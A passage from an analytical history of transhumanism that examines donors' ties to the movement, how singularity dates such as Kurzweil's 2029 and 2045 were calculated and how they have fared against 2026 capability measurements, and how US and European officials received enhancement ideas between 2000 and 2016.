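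Martine Rothblatt, who made her fortune in satellite radio and pharmaceuticals, is a much clearer example of a donor with ties to transhumanism. In 2011 she publicly linked transhumanism with transgender rights and welcomed the "further transcendence of arbitrary biology". Her Terasem Movement paid for the 2012 survey of transhumanists, and she gave MIRI $25,000. Buterin has ties to the movement too. Dvorsky says that Buterin "subscribes to transhumanist thinking" and that his father used to attend the Toronto Transhumanist Association's meetings. Buterin gave MIRI more than $5 million, though Dvorsky's account doesn't show that the meetings were the reason.

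Thiel's 2006 gift is good evidence that some executives adopted the ideas. He promised the money when few people expected ageing research to make anyone rich and the press treated de Grey as an eccentric. Thiel also invested in longevity companies, so his charity and business interests overlapped somewhat, but a gift to a non-profit would have been a slow and uncertain way to promote those interests.

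Musk is harder to classify. Dvorsky says Musk based Neuralink, his brain implant company, on two transhumanist principles: that brains can be linked to computers and that artificial superintelligence is coming. Musk has said that enhanced brains could protect people from hostile machines. If he means it, an idea that Vinge and the transhumanists discussed in the 1990s helped motivate the company. But university researchers had already put electrodes into patients' brains for medical reasons, so someone with no interest in superintelligence could have built much the same product.

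Altman also has an obvious commercial reason to make the case for AGI today, and a close reading of his essays, like Barkett's, can't show what he would have done without it. A third possibility for all of them is that executives and Extropians arrived at similar hopes without either group persuading the other, since they read many of the same science fiction novels and popular science books, and probably many of the same issues of *Wired*.

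As with the founding of the AGI companies, the most useful evidence would be early private documents. If superintelligence first came up in Neuralink's drafts for investors or the press, the company probably adopted that language after deciding to build the product. To find out whether donors influenced the groups they funded, historians would need those groups' grant agreements and board minutes. A condition that made a group drop one project and start another would show that the donor had changed its agenda, while a grant with no conditions would suggest that the donor had chosen a group whose agenda he already liked.

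## How singularity dates are calculated and how they have fared

Most of the famous singularity dates, including the 2045 on *TIME*'s cover, come from arithmetic about the falling price of computing.

*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, on the Extropy Institute's website, gave about 2035 as the most common guess for the date of the singularity. The answer, by Dani Eder, Peter McCluskey and Robert Munafo, defined the singularity as the time when technology advances fastest, before physical limits slow it down. It also identified a problem with Vinge's version, a horizon beyond which nobody can say anything useful. Such a horizon should recede as people approach it, so no predicted date for reaching it could come true.

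| Source | Predicted event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Hardware as powerful as a human brain | Before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | Within thirty years |
| Extropian FAQ, 1998 | The start of the fastest technological progress in history | About 2035 |
| Kurzweil, since 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test by convincing judges in conversation that it is human | By 2029 |
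| Kurzweil, 2005 | One year's new machine intelligence is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence | 2045 |

In 1995 seven Extropians, including Eric Drexler and Nick Szabo, also estimated dates for other advances they hoped for, such as indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that would consume asteroids. Max More was more careful and refused to date a major advance in life extension because it depended on breakthroughs that nobody could time. In a message quoted in Hanson's *The Problem with Futurism* (1998), he complained that a reporter had misrepresented his refusal.

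### The Extropians' arithmetic

Eder, McCluskey and Munafo compared the cost of brains with the cost of computers:

1. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing up to 1,000 times a second, which makes 10¹⁷ bits per second.
2. A personal computer of 1998 handled about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ bits per second. For the cost of hiring one engineer, a company could buy about 100 of them, or 2 × 10¹² bits per second.
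3. The engineer's brain was therefore about 50,000 times more powerful than the computers.
4. Computing power per dollar doubled every two years, so it would take sixteen doublings, or 32 years, to close the gap.

Adding 32 years to 1998 gives 2030, and the other five years are unexplained. The estimate of the brain's computing power matters much more. The two estimates in the WTA's FAQ are about ten doublings apart, so at two years per doubling, the choice between them moves the date by about twenty years.

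### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

Kurzweil thinks the doubling itself speeds up. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he calls this the law of accelerating returns and explains that engineers use each generation of technology to build the next. Any one technology eventually can't be improved further, which gives researchers a reason to develop a replacement. They developed the transistor, for example, when nobody could make vacuum tubes any smaller in the 1950s. By his count, Moore's law describes the fifth such technology, and by 2010 the price-performance of computing had improved at an accelerating rate for 110 years.

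Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, applies this to the brain. He estimates that 10¹⁶ calculations per second are enough to reproduce what a brain does, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2020. He allowed about another decade for the software, which gives human-level AI by 2029. By 2045, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for all human brains together (ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each). He chose that year for the singularity because a trillion dollars spent on computers could then buy a billion such machines.

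A rise from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ is a factor of ten billion, or 33.2 doublings. Each doubling has to take about nine months for the rise to fit into 25 years. If each takes 18 months, the rise takes 50 years and the singularity date moves to 2070. With the Extropians' figure of two years, it moves to 2086.

Hardware fell well short of the first target. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a graphics card that went on sale for $699 in 2020, does about 3 × 10¹³ standard calculations per second, or about 4 × 10¹³ per $1,000, which is more than 200 times too slow. The programmer Dan Luu, who has graded the predictions of well-known futurists, thinks Kurzweil drew the wrong curve because he added a very old point from before silicon chips to the data on chips, which made the fitted line bend upwards. Semiconductor engineers already expected the fastest improvement to be temporary, so Kurzweil could have learned this by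 asking them.

### From computing power to intelligence

A correct forecast of computing power would not give a date for human-level AI, because someone also has to know what software to run. In 1988, Moravec estimated how much computing power would match a human brain and forecast when computers would reach it. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached that level in 2005, years earlier than he forecast, but nobody could make it think like a person.

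In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind" from "insight". Grind is hard work and money, and people can predict its results fairly well. Insight is an unexpected new idea, and hardly anyone tries to predict when one will come. They give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, since nobody could sensibly predict when it will be proved. A forecast that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed assumes that only grind is needed. It requires a separate argument that no new insight is necessary, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasters left this out.

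Kurzweil expected much of the knowledge needed to build human-level AI to come from brain scans, whose resolution he said was doubling every year. Today's language models instead learn mostly from text. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, his date will have been correct even though he was largely wrong about how it would be developed.

He also expected progress to follow the computing power an ordinary person could buy for $1,000, but AI companies didn't wait for computing to become that cheap. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing used to train the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months, which is faster than even Kurzweil's nine months. If computing per dollar doubles every 18 months, cheaper chips account for growth of only about 1.6-fold a year. Most of the rest must come from larger budgets and longer training runs.

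Budgets can't grow that fast for long. Even at the lower rate, companies would have to increase their spending and training time about 2.5-fold a year, or nearly 10,000-fold over a decade. The biggest technology companies already invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure.

Forecasters still compare computers with brains. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model, built for Open Philanthropy in 2020, put the median date for AGI around 2050. Analysts who later applied newer trends to such models got dates around 2030. Sarma and colleagues warn that modest changes to the biological estimates can move the forecast by decades, and that modellers assume the link between a brain's worth of computing and AGI without demonstrating it.

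### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala made the best-known attempt to study predicted dates for AI collectively. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers at the Singularity Institute, had searched literature published since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 contained a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year for human-level AI. He used the midpoint of a range, or the date at which the probability reached 50 percent if someone gave probabilities. When someone predicted only a weaker AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged, so the data mix somewhat different events.

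Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Forecasters most often expected AI in about twenty years, with 34 of the 95 predictions falling 16 to 25 years after they were made. The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 followed much the same pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public data had no column for expertise. They had instead used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and had misread its label "expert authority" as meaning that the person was an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and I. J. Good therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, admitted the error and pointed out that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published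 their data.

Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by the forecasters' actual backgrounds:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People who had chosen to work on AGI were the most optimistic group, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work. The numbers are small, but the preference for dates about two decades away remained after the correction in every group except the last.

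Forecasters may prefer dates about twenty years away because they are close enough to make the forecasters' work seem important and too distant for anyone to check soon. Somebody who says "twenty years" in 1965 and again in 2005 has told us nothing about AI. But the second prediction can still come true, and several made between 2005 and 2010 now look rather good.

### Whether people predict it just before they die

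A less charitable theory is that people predict the singularity will arrive just in time to save them from death. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, presented it in a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she collected public predictions of when people would download their minds into computers, and every date matched the year in which the forecaster would turn seventy. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

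Kevin Kelly, who had edited *Wired*, revived the idea in 2007 in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, and proposed a law that most favourable predictions about technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. In his own chart of singularity dates, about half fell before the forecaster's death, assuming everyone lived to 100. The chart supports the law poorly, since half is not a majority and few people live to 100.

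Armstrong and Sotala tested the more specific claim that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the pattern Maes described did not appear. The later mistake about experts does not affect this result.

The test does not fully settle the question, because Maes had looked only at people who hoped to download their minds, while Armstrong and Sotala included anyone who had predicted a date for human-level AI. The theory might still hold for a smaller group of people hoping for rescue. Kurzweil fits Maes's version badly, since he was born in 1948 and turned seventy in 2018, 27 years before his predicted date of 2045. He fits Kelly's looser version because he would be 97 in 2045, but a theory that allows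 for a lifespan that long rules out very few predictions.

### Kurzweil's score

Kurzweil made 147 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He later rated 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups together give the 86 percent accuracy that his admirers often quote, while Luu puts his accuracy at 7 percent.

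Kurzweil and Luu didn't mark the same predictions, and they used very different standards. Luu marked Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited in an article repeating the 86 percent figure. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would commonly be part of clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as correct partly because people wore iPods as pins. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboards, and he counted music players and cameras as computers. These readings are possible, but few people who read the predictions in 1999 would have expected them to be so easy to satisfy.

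Kurzweil replies that critics pick out his failures and ignore the rest. He also says that his predictions refer to decades rather than exact years, so one that comes true slightly late should count. He has a point about selection, since one critic he mentions listed only three correct predictions and five false ones.

Independent volunteers are a better guide to the accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions than Kurzweil or a critic. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used volunteers to assess the predictions in his 1999 book, and concluded that the predictions were surprisingly good but his own assessment of them was very inaccurate. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil: The Results*, a later round of volunteer grading, observed in 2020 that many of his software predictions had come true only in the previous few years. Speech recognition,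 live captions and translation apps had arrived, but carbon nanotube chips had not.

A forecaster's accuracy rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, mostly for very conservative predictions and for taking the other side of people's bad bets. The 1999 forecast of human-level AI for 2029 was much riskier, and its success would matter more than that of a hundred safe guesses.

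Kurzweil's record on lifespan is worse. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years, medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, a delay of 18 years in the space of 15. Luu traces the original error to Kurzweil's starting figure, which was that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually. The actual rise was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

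### What models can do in late 2026

Kurzweil had no direct measure of progress towards human-level AI, so he used computing power as a substitute. Researchers can now measure what AI systems do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks that skilled people have also done and calculates each model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

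The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, models would reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, in roughly nine and a half months. This extrapolation could go wrong for the same reasons as Kurzweil's, but the quantity it uses is closer to what people mean by intelligence.

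The tasks favour the models, though, because developers can more easily train a model on work that a computer can check automatically, such as code and mathematics, than on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can replace someone for 27 hours of ordinary office work, and a model that fails half the time still needs somebody to check it.

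Good's argument depends on whether AI speeds up AI research. The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check these findings properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

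In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it had already built an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Two months later it estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. OpenAI chose both the target and the tests, so outsiders should judge its success by what the system can do rather than by what OpenAI calls it.

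### How forecasters set dates now

Forecasters combine such measurements with surveys, betting and judgement. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, explains its methods in more detail than most. Its members at first used METR's time horizon to estimate when there would be an "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

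That change came partly from data, including a faster doubling time for the horizon, and partly from judgement. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need to manage three-year tasks with 80 percent reliability, but he lowered this to one year because a new model had impressed him. At his estimate of four months per doubling, this reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months.

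In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the speed-up and assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5, and doubling it repeatedly gives speed-ups of 2, 3, 5 and 9.

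The group also grades its own predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75 percent. After METR's report on Anthropic appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They published quickly and warned of possible errors. Their case for 2027 becomes much weaker if the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range.

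| Forecast or target | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 (median) |
| The same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 (median) |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website, early 2026 | AGI, by a fairly easy definition | About 2033 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

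The survey and Metaculus figures come from Sarma and colleagues, who used language models to write most of their first draft and had human researchers check it. The survey's median for the first event had been 2060 a year earlier. Its medians for the two events are 69 years apart, which is hard to reconcile because a machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every job. The gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the wording of the question.

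Some of the remaining disagreement arises because forecasters are dating different stages. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. American factories, for example, took two to four decades after adopting electricity to become much more productive. Other disagreements are about the technology itself. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks today's language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they have no model of the world and can't plan. In 2024 he said human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and possibly much longer.

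Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them gave it an 81 percent chance, and another quarter gave it 30 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. A 30 percent forecast doesn't rule out that result, but progress in mathematics was much faster than the pessimists expected.

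### The old dates today

The earliest dates, such as Good's 2000 and Yudkowsky's 2021, were too early. Moravec's first date was about right for hardware but far too early for intelligence.

The thirty years in Vinge's forecast ended in 2023, when no machine had greater general intelligence than people. But his outer limit of 2030 looks much more plausible now than it did in 2010, when Chalmers doubted that even human-level AI would arrive before 2040.

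Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI has held up best. It is later than the AI Futures Project's current forecast and earlier than the one from the survey of researchers. In 1999 the date was thirty years away, outside the usual range of 16 to 25 years for such predictions, and he deserves some credit for not pushing it back as time passed. His 2045 date for the singularity is too far away to judge, and it depends on an amount of computing that hardware improving at its usual pace would not provide until about 2070.

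The predictions about bodies and brains have fared far worse. Nobody has uploaded a human mind or gained an indefinite lifespan. In the 1990s, David Krieger guessed in the Extropian FAQ that machines able to build almost anything atom by atom were 20 or 25 years away. That period ended by 2024 at the latest, and no such machines exist.

Transhumanists can answer that superhuman AI was always supposed to come first and invent these things. Kelly described people who expected such an AI to develop mind downloading almost at once. That would excuse the delay so far, but not Kurzweil's original lifespan forecast, which he dated decades before his singularity. It also overlooks the time experiments take, since even a very intelligent machine would have to wait years to find out whether a treatment helps people live longer.

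## Policy from 2000 to 2016 and the official reception of transhumanist ideas

Between 2000 and 2016, officials in the United States and Europe often discussed human enhancement, some treating it as a research goal and others as a threat. They paid much less attention to the singularity and didn't base their recommendations on a predicted date for it.

### A workshop on improving human performance

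In December 2001 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Commerce held a workshop on "converging technologies", meaning nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC). Mihail Roco, an engineer in charge of the NSF's nanotechnology initiatives, and William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist at the NSF, edited the resulting report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002).

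The sociologist Steve Fuller interviewed Roco for several hours and described the reasoning behind the initiative. According to Fuller (2009), in *Knowledge politics and new converging technologies*, it went roughly like this:

1. The nanometre is the smallest scale at which engineers can manipulate matter without running into quantum uncertainty.
2. Working at that scale brings modest improvements soon, such as better ways to clear arteries or repair nerves.
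3. Those improvements open up new research in biology and computing, and eventually in the science of the mind.
4. Governments should therefore fund the four fields together and use early successes to pay for more ambitious work.

The contributors mostly looked about twenty years ahead, to the early 2020s. They predicted fast connections between brains and machines, which would transform factories, control cars and "ensure military superiority". A system called the Communicator would overcome barriers of language, distance and disability. One contributor imagined a new sense that would let people take in a whole book at once. Another, Warren Robinett, discussed running a human mind on computer hardware, which he thought would bring immortality and travel at the speed of light.

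The twenty years are now over. Translation software does part of what the Communicator was meant to do, and some patients can control a computer through a brain implant, but nobody can absorb a whole book instantly.

*Carried Away with Convergence*, a 2003 editorial in The New Atlantis, mocked the report's "breathless futurism" and complained that the contributors hardly considered what might go wrong. The editors also noticed that early versions had warned of an "unpredictable catastrophe" if people failed to act boldly, a warning that later versions left out. Drafts like these could help show who influenced the report, especially if they revealed who had asked for the passages on uploading.

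### How far the report was transhumanist

Christopher Coenen, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology who has advised the German parliament, argues that transhumanist ideas and activists heavily influenced the initiative. In *Transhumanism in Emerging Technoscience as a Challenge for the Humanities* (2014), he calls Bainbridge "a senior transhumanist" and stresses that people at the first workshop seriously discussed uploading. He quotes a 2004 essay in which Bainbridge suggested that people might one day see their biological lives as "extended childhoods" before real life began in cyberspace.

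Bainbridge's other writing supports this description of him. In *The Transhuman Heresy*, an article in the IEET's journal, Bainbridge (2005) predicted that established religions would try to suppress transhumanism because it threatened their monopoly on eternal life. He tested the idea with a questionnaire that he handed out first at Transvision 2003, a transhumanist conference, and later at colleges. Among people with no doubt that God exists, 10 percent approved of a character's plan to have his mind scanned into a computer, compared with 28 percent of everyone else. The 435 respondents were not a random sample, since he had sought out people with strong views.

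In the same article, Bainbridge cited the converging technologies reports as a sign that transhumanism's "grand goal" might soon be possible. He was using a government-sponsored report he had helped edit to make the movement's aims look realistic. But the conference, the essay and the article all came after the 2002 report. They are evidence of his sympathies, but they don't show that a transhumanist organisation had planned any of it. At least one member of the Extropians list learned of the report only after it was published. Davis (2002), in *ConvergingTechnologies*, asked the list that July whether anyone had seen it and said he had read only the titles.

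Coenen's case also depends on a very broad definition. He dates transhumanism as an ideology to the years between 1870 and 1930 and counts writers such as H. G. Wells, so almost any official hope of transforming human beings can look transhumanist. Fuller cites such a hope from long before there was a movement, a 1934 policy statement for the Rockefeller Foundation in which Warren Weaver asked whether genetics could produce "superior men" and whether scientists could create "a new science of Man". The foundation went on to fund much of the work that became molecular biology. American science funders could therefore have arrived at the idea of improving people without the Extropians.

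Fuller also suggests that Roco had a more mundane motive, which was to attract students to physics and chemistry. Demand for physicists and chemists had fallen after the Cold War, and student numbers were declining. An exciting account of nanotechnology would have helped with recruitment even if nobody at the NSF was interested in immortality.

Enhancement reached the third of the four levels in the workshop report, because the editors adopted it as a premise. Their plan was to combine the four fields to improve human performance, and little of it would remain without that aim. The transhumanist movement deserves some of the credit through Bainbridge, though it's hard to say how much. A workshop report also has far less authority than government policy.

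Singularity dates had no comparable role. Fuller reports that Roco contrasted his own "fast but focused" approach with the more "science fictional" one of Eric Drexler and Ray Kurzweil. Roco had a professional reason to keep his distance, since nanotechnology researchers had by then disowned Drexler, whose scenario of self-copying machines running out of control had alarmed the public. But if an official trying to raise money considered association with Kurzweil a liability, Kurzweil's dates can't have influenced funders much.

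### What the money paid for

The contributors wanted a national research programme, but Congress never created one for NBIC on the scale of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which predated the report. Smaller efforts followed. Fuller describes NSF grants that paid doctoral students to work across departments, and an effort to get companies to develop NBIC products quickly. There were also further conferences and books.

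The best-known military project, the Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is weaker evidence of the report's influence than it seems, because it was founded in March 2002, three months before the report came out. The institute involved 44 professors and aimed to develop a light battlesuit that would stop bullets and add muscular strength, which fits the theme of improving human performance.

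Fuller thought the Americans were winning the argument over what "converging technologies" meant. Before 2002 the phrase had appeared mostly in work on business information systems and teaching, and afterwards it usually referred to the NSF's project. He left open whether this would change science itself. To prove the highest level of influence, historians would need NSF records showing that the agency paid for enhancement research it would otherwise have rejected. Evidence that existing research in chemistry and materials had been renamed would not be enough.

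### The European answer

The European Commission responded by setting up a group of 25 experts, with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann as rapporteur, which met four times in the first half of 2004. The group's report, *Converging Technologies* (Nordmann, 2004), noted that the American initiative had raised alarm about "transhumanist ambitions" to turn humans into machines.

The group's main objection was that improving human performance is only one possible goal for converging technologies. It defined these as technologies and fields of knowledge that help one another "in the pursuit of a common goal", which means that somebody has to choose the goal. The group wanted Europeans to choose several goals of their own and to involve the public and social scientists in the choice.

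| | American report, 2002 | European report, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Improving human performance | Many goals, such as treating obesity or processing natural language |
| Mind and body | Brain implants, new senses and perhaps uploading | Engineering "for" the mind and body, not "of" them |
| Public concerns | Scientists and government should counter them | Researchers should take them into account from the start |
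| Military uses | About thirty pages on national security | A strict line between military aims and European research |

Engineering "for" the mind might mean software that helps people make better decisions, while engineering "of" the mind would mean changing the brain. The distinction is less clear than it sounds. One European project that the report describes with approval was an artificial hand that patients would control through electrodes in their muscles or chips implanted in their nervous systems. The group seems to have accepted putting electronics into patients' bodies but objected to enhancing healthy people.

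Nordmann also questioned the predictions, writing that some American visions of cognitive enhancement underestimated how complex thinking is, and that both enthusiasts and critics assumed everybody would want or need a brain implant once one existed. The second objection is useful because a technology can work and still find few buyers.

The group made 16 recommendations, including a permanent observatory to monitor such research. Its members spoke only for themselves, but according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* for a later European research project, people came to see their approach as the official European one. Fuller found that scholars cited the group's report much less than the American one, and usually only as a critique of the American one.

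Europe also provides the best evidence that talk of enhancement changed what officials did. In a June 2003 newsletter, the Commission's foresight unit said it planned an expert group "in order to deal with the questions" in Roco and Bainbridge's American report. The Commission would probably not have set up the group without that report, so this is influence at the fourth level. However, the action was modest, and the officials were responding to an idea that many of their experts disliked. The influence can also be traced only to the report, not directly to a transhumanist association.

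Germany's parliament had started earlier, in 2001, when its technology assessment office began a study of nanotechnology. The office's director decided to put Drexler's and the transhumanists' visions in a separate chapter from the technical material. Coenen, who worked on the study, recalls that every party in the Bundestag was more enthusiastic about nanotechnology than the study team was, but that politicians often repeated the team's warnings against futurism. German officials therefore reached the second level, since they discussed these ideas in an official document but did not plan around them.

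The same Karlsruhe institute continued to study the subject. It was one of five bodies behind *Technology Assessment on Converging Technologies* (Berloznik and Casert, 2006), an assessment for the European Parliament. Nanowerk's *The debate about converging technologies* (2008) announced another study for the German parliament, a 266-page report by Coenen himself. The number of official studies shows that parliaments remained interested, but fewer independent experts thought transhumanism mattered than that number suggests.

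### Kass, Fukuyama and the President's Council on Bioethics

The President's Council on Bioethics argued against enhancement while another part of the US government was promoting it. President George W. Bush created the council in November 2001, days before the NSF's workshop. Its first chairman was Leon Kass, a doctor and philosopher, and its members included the political scientist Francis Fukuyama.

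The council's 2003 report, *Beyond Therapy*, dealt with four hopes that transhumanists share: better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls. The council accepted that safety and unequal access were serious problems, but its deeper objections would apply even to a safe drug that everyone could afford. It argued that someone who wins a race or overcomes grief with a pill may have achieved less than someone who does so through effort. It also worried that people who expect to live for centuries might feel less urgency about their lives and leave less room for the young.

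Transhumanists can answer that people already use coffee, glasses and vaccines without feeling that their achievements belong to someone else. The objection to long life is also rather broad, since it would have counted against the doubling of life expectancy since the nineteenth century.

Fukuyama was more worried about equality. In his 2002 book *Our Posthuman Future*, he argued that equal rights depend on a shared human nature, which biotechnology could change. If some people then became far more capable than others, they might claim more rights. In 2004, when *Foreign Policy* magazine asked several writers to name the world's most dangerous idea, he chose transhumanism. His fear is reasonable as a political prediction, because powerful groups have often treated others as inferior, but it is weaker as a philosophical argument. People already differ greatly in intelligence and strength,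 and the law can still give them the same rights.

Fukuyama's essay shows that at least one government adviser knew of the movement. But the council's interest in enhancement had other sources. Kass had been writing against the technological remaking of human life since the 1970s, and the council also had cloning, antidepressants and genetic testing to discuss. The council recommended no new laws in *Beyond Therapy*. In 2002 a majority of its members had called for a ban on cloning to produce children and a four-year moratorium on cloning for research, but Congress enacted neither. Transhumanism itself therefore reached only the first level here, and singularity dates played no visible part. The Extropy Institute held an online summit against the council, which suggests that Kass affected the transhumanists at least as much as they affected him.

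### Congress and "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)"

In April 2003 Kurzweil testified before the House Science Committee, which was considering the social effects of nanotechnology alongside a bill to authorise up to $350 million for research at the NSF (House Science Committee, *Hearing on H.R. 766*, 2003). In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, he opposed Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research. He argued that nanotechnology was not a single field that anybody could abandon, and that people had a moral duty to continue because technology could still relieve so much suffering.

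The bill already existed, so Kurzweil's testimony can't explain the funding. But the nanotechnology act that Congress passed later that year requires officials to consider ethical and social concerns, including the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop AI that exceeds human capacity. The act gives no source for this idea and no date for such an AI. Kurzweil may have inspired the wording, but so may Joy, whose essay policymakers were still discussing years later. The committee's papers could show where the provision came from. If it came from Kurzweil, it would be a small but real case of the fourth level. Without evidence from those papers, only the first level is certain.

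A 2007 report from Congress's Joint Economic Committee is much more explicit about the singularity. *Nanotechnology*, written by the committee's senior economist Joseph Kennedy, uses Roco's timetable of four generations of nanotechnology products, from sunscreen to machines designed atom by atom. It adds a fifth stage called "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)", with a footnote to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*.

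Kennedy's date of 2020 is earlier than Kurzweil's 2045, and he seems to have chosen it because Roco's fourth generation ended that year. Elsewhere in the study he mentioned futurists who expected the great change around the middle of the century, closer to Kurzweil's date.

Kennedy also got the mathematics wrong. He wrote that every exponential curve eventually reaches a point, the singularity, where its growth rate becomes "almost infinite". Something that doubles every two years becomes enormous, but it keeps growing at the same percentage rate forever and never suddenly takes off. Growth by repeated doubling can reach infinity by a particular date only if each doubling takes less time than the last, as in Solomonoff's series.

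The study's recommendations were much more ordinary. Kennedy wanted companies to label products that contain nanomaterials, to give their safety test results to the Food and Drug Administration, and to be able to collaborate more easily on safety research. He also suggested giving the National Nanotechnology Initiative its own budget. None of these recommendations depends on a singularity or on the section about it, and he introduced his next point with the words "Whether or not one believes in the Singularity".

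This is a clear case of the second level, because an official document cites the idea and its best-known advocate, but it is a fairly modest one. Bergeson (2007) explained in *Joint Economic Committee of Congress Releases a New Study on Nanotechnology* that the study came from Representative Jim Saxton, the committee's ranking minority member, so it was not a plan backed by the party in control of Congress. Supporters of radical nanotechnology were still pleased. The Foresight Institute's *Visionary Congressional report on nanotechnology* highlighted the study's description of products built from molecular machines.

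Kennedy's most useful evidence is his remark that, despite Joy's fears, there was "relatively little serious debate among policymakers" about long-term threats to human existence. He had no reason to play down such a debate among his colleagues, and he had just written a section on the singularity himself.

### The White House on superintelligence in 2016

By 2016, advances in machine learning had brought AI to the attention of the White House, which held a series of public workshops and invited comments. It published the 161 responses it received. One came from MIRI, so the evidence that officials received its views does not depend on advocates' claims.

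In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report described the idea of an "intelligence explosion" or "singularity" and the fear that humans might lose control or die out, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

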